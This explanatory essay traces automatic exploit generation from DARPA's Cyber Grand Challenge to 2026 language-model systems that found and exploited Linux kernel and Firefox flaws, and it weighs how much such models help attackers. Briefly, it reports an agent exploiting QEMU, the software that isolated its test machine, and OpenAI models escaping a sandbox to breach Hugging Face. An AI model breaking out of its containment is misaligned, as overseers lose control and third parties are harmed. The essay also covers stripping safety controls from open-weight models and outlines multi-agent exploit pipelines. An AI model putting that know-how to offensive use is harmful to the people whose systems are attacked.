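Brumley thought people were better at abstraction, at sensing which code was worth attention and at inventing new kinds of attack, while Mayhem could look only for the kinds of vulnerability its makers had programmed it to find. The machine was better at precision, brute force and working on many programs at once. At one point the winning team suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could keep track of a combination of branches and values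 too complicated for a person to follow.

Shellphish had also qualified for the human contest, where its members played alongside Mechanical Phish and finished tenth. They used the target programs normally while looking for bugs, and the machine used their inputs as starting points for its own search. This got it deep into programs it could not have explored alone. More than half the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish building on human input, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues.

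### What separated the contest from real software

Some of the technology did move on to real programs. DARPA released all the code that the machines had produced. The contest also made angr, the analysis framework under Mechanical Phish, much more reliable, and other laboratories and companies now use it. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes running Mayhem on objdump, a common tool for inspecting compiled programs. Other people had already fuzzed its code heavily, and new bug reports had become rare, but Mayhem found more than ten new bugs in about 60 hours on one workstation. Three corrupted memory and so might have let an attacker run code. Most of the others could only reveal the contents of the program's memory.

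This is good evidence that the technology could find bugs, but weaker evidence that it could exploit real software automatically, because DARPA had removed much of the difficulty from the contest. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system with only seven system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system), compared with more than 300 on Linux. A symbolic engine needs a model of each call, so this saved the teams much work. The programs were so small that using one extra page of memory could reduce a patch's score to zero. In the qualifying round they used no outside libraries, and nearly all were compiled without optimisation, which made them easier to analyse. Every program was also certain to contain a vulnerability. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which was held in a desert and whose entrants would have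 done badly in a city. DARPA left real software to its later AI Cyber Challenge.

Even under these conditions, the best attacker failed on 67 of the 82 programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues blame errors in their code, but also a limit of the method. Mechanical Phish had set techniques for exploiting four types of crash, such as one in which the input overwrites the address of the next instruction. A human exploit writer often uses other functions of the program first, so that memory is in the right state when the bug occurs. Mechanical Phish couldn't go back and do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to produce a crash with memory already in that state.

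This problem, which Heelan's doctoral thesis also described, is especially severe for heap bugs. The damage from a heap overflow depends on what lies next to the buffer, which depends on the order in which the program has requested and released blocks of memory. The solver can choose different input bytes, but no choice will help if the program never puts anything useful beside the buffer during that run.

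## What have language models changed, and how much do they help attackers?

AEG, Mayhem and the contest machines used fixed rules to choose which paths to explore and how to attack a bug, while human exploit writers used experience. Language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code, can now do much of this work. They suggest where a bug might be and what to try, and change the plan when an attempt fails.

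### A suggestion, then a test

Sean Heelan, whose 2009 software used a solver to turn crashes into exploits, was early to try finding flaws with language models. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he found a zero-day in 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model, which had no tools for running the program. The flaw was in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. (The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory and hardware.) Heelan used another flaw in the same code as a benchmark. The programmer had apparently assumed that after a failed login, the kernel would either replace its record of the user or never use that record again. Neither is always true. A careful reader can notice this from the code, whereas a symbolic execution engine would first have to reach the right combination of paths.

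A model can also misread code, and its mistakes can sound as plausible as its correct findings. Later systems therefore test the model's suggestions by running the program, as AEG did with its exploits. Testing matters more for a model's answers than for a solver's, which are guaranteed to be correct if the formulas are.

Fuzzing is still useful. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes how engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used a model to build a fuzzing laboratory covering dozens of entry points. The system tracked which code the fuzzers had reached, used that to decide where to go next, and discarded weak leads. The job took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimated it would have taken at least several weeks by hand.

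DARPA tested this combination in its AI Cyber Challenge, using real open-source projects in which it had planted flaws. In the August 2025 final, the seven finalists' cyber reasoning systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's results. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. However, the results are weak evidence of how much such systems would help attackers, because DARPA gave points for finding and patching flaws and didn't require exploits. A system could prove a flaw with an input that triggered it.

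### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

Much stronger evidence about exploits came in October 2026, when OpenAI ran an unreleased cybersecurity model on the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the system validated 948 local privilege-escalation flaws and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Such a flaw lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it.

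*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the stages. "Scout" agents (copies of the model that work independently with tools) picked the code most worth examining. "Analyst" agents read it and flagged suspicious logic. A third group tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a fourth tried to exploit the confirmed flaws. The system then drafted patches for people to review.

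The scouts chose about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026). The analysts flagged 2,308 possible flaws in them, and the third group reproduced 1,724, or about three-quarters. The system produced 1,169 working exploits, but the final count is 948 because some used the same flaw. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) adds that the virtual machines ran a standard version of Linux with its protections on. These include the kernel's own form of ASLR, a defence that AEG and Mayhem did not try to defeat.

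It is unclear how many of the 948 flaws were zero-days. When the ten days of running and analysis ended, 61 had fixes in the kernel and 43 had fixes in preparation. Another 299, almost a third of the total, were under public discussion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). These counts include other people's independent work, and OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports, so they don't show who found each flaw first. If the three groups don't overlap, 545 flaws were in none of them.

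Google's kernelCTF contest uses a hardened version of Linux that exposes less of the kernel to attack. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that only 21 of the privilege-escalation exploits worked there, so careful configuration seems to stop the great majority of them. But contestants had demonstrated only 26 such exploits there in all of 2026, so one run nearly matched the year's total.

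The exploits were also more varied than those of earlier systems. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. OpenNET recounts that one exploit kept crashing, and an agent traced the crashes to a bug in QEMU, the software that isolated the test machine. The system then wrote an exploit for QEMU as well.

### From Firefox fixes to exploits

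OpenAI's model was not available to the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe using it to attack Firefox during the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers.

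KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in its source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. Researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and gave it no further help. The model had to work out which changes fixed security flaws, choose which flaws to use, and build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

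GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. By comparison, the patch-based exploits of 2008 mostly only crashed their targets at first.

The six successes may not be independent, though. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections, and Ament and colleagues seem to describe one flaw that all these attacks shared. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed. Still, an attack that needs an unpublished flaw takes more than the ability to read patches.

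Other models can do this too, even without source code. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's publicly available models built some as well when the company turned off their safeguards.

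### Why $1,279 is not sixty times $21

At first sight, exploits have become much more expensive since the Debian study, in which Mayhem's cost about $21 each. But the three prices are for very different things:

| | Mayhem, Debian | OpenAI, Linux kernel | Epoch AI, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $21 per exploit | $1,279 per exploitable flaw | About $1,000 per version |
| Target | Tens of thousands of programs, many of them small | One very large program | One very large program |
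| Starting point | Compiled programs | Source code | Source code and published fixes |
| Standard defences | Not attempted | Switched on | Switched on |
| What an attacker gains | Usually nothing new | Full control of a machine they already have access to | Files from anyone who visits a web page |
| What the price covers | Estimated computer rental | Finding, testing, exploiting and patching | Computing for the attack, after costly preparation |

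The prices depend heavily on what they include. OpenAI's average for developing a successful exploit was only $359, and the rest of the $1,279 went on the other stages. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. None of the three prices includes the salaries of the people who built the systems.

OpenAI's own earlier run is a better guide to the trend. In July 2026 its GPT-5.6 Sol model found and exploited 166 kernel flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost fell by almost 60% in three months, to $1,279, even though developers had spent those months fixing the kernel. OpenNET compares the $1,279 with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one such exploit. Contest prizes have to attract people with rare skills, so they aren't production costs, but the gap is wide enough to matter to anyone who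 would otherwise have to hire those people.

### The claim about untrained attackers

The decade after 2011 did not support Avgerinos and colleagues' claim that year that it was "unfounded" to assume untrained attackers would have difficulty with zero-days. AEG worked only on easy kinds of bug, and in 2016 a much better machine still came last against human teams. In 2026, Anthropic described exploit development as the step most held up by a shortage of reverse-engineering experts. That shortage should have eased years earlier if AEG had put zero-days within reach of untrained people. Ament and colleagues also write that attacks in the patch gap used to take significant time and expertise, or special access to the best models.

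The claim is much closer to true now. Anthropic reports that non-experts can use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities. Ament and colleagues designed their experiment to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and GLM 5.3 needed little guidance once it was running. Building the test environment took money and presumably skill, so Heelan's objection that AEG would take as much training as it saved still has some force. It is weaker here, because learning to write a multi-stage browser exploit takes more than a couple of days. But Epoch AI's experiment did not measure uplift directly, which would require comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.

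### The debate over uplift

One argument that language models give attackers little extra help is that automatic exploit generation is older than the models, and skilled attackers already had fuzzers, solvers and analysis frameworks. Another is that defenders can use the new models too, often before attackers can, and once users install a fix, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, and Mozilla has begun shipping updates, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Even GLM 5.3 has helped defenders uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, according to TechSpot (2026).

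The argument about skilled attackers is the weakest of these, because the models also help experts do things they could not do before. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Code tool to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, including heap overflows. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes him telling a conference, "I have never found one of these in my life before." Carlini has an interest in promoting the product, but other people can check the flaws.

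Those who expect language models to help attackers a lot also point to the models' generality, and the record supports them. Nearly all of AEG's and Mayhem's exploits were for stack overflows, so an attacker with a different kind of target gained little from either system. The same sort of language model can attack a kernel, a browser or the software that isolates a test machine.

Downloadable weights are another concern. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests and ban users, but it loses this control once people have the weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users of such models can remove the safety controls. When Z.ai introduced GLM 5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Ament and colleagues called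 it widely available. They described their work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider refused it, so they did not have to remove any controls.

Keeping the best models private therefore delays attackers' access to similar abilities, but not for long. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability "Critical" under its own safety framework. If the gap stays the same, people could download a model of similar ability by the middle of 2027.

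Whether defenders or attackers gain more overall is a separate question, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it.

### Real attacks and the backlog of fixes

State-backed and criminal groups are adopting frameworks in which several AI agents work together, and are using them to carry out multi-stage intrusions faster, according to Google findings reported in November in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). This helps organised groups, but it is not evidence that novices have become dangerous. AI intrusions can also begin without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*).

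TechSpot describes a "torrent" of bugs found by AI, but more recorded vulnerabilities may not lead to many more attacks. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities, and sceptics can reasonably argue that they will ignore nearly all of the new ones too. If that share stays the same, however, the number of exploited flaws will grow with the total. Counts of exploited flaws leave out unnoticed attacks, and they don't show how many of those flaws attackers found or used with AI.

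So many critical flaws were disclosed in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw that month as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also took the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs.

That optimism depends on fixes keeping up with discoveries. When OpenAI finished its search, the kernel had fixes for only 61 of the 948 flaws, though ten days is a short time to fix them. TechSpot reports that Linux developers now fix nearly 2,000 recorded vulnerabilities per kernel release, up from about 500. But a fix in the kernel has to reach the versions of Linux that people use. In October, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat had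 no fix yet for a serious network flaw that Anthropic had already exploited in its own research.

Defenders who find a flaw first therefore have an advantage only if they also deliver the fix first. The Firefox experiment showed that publishing a fix early can help attackers. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM 5.3 needed less than two days.
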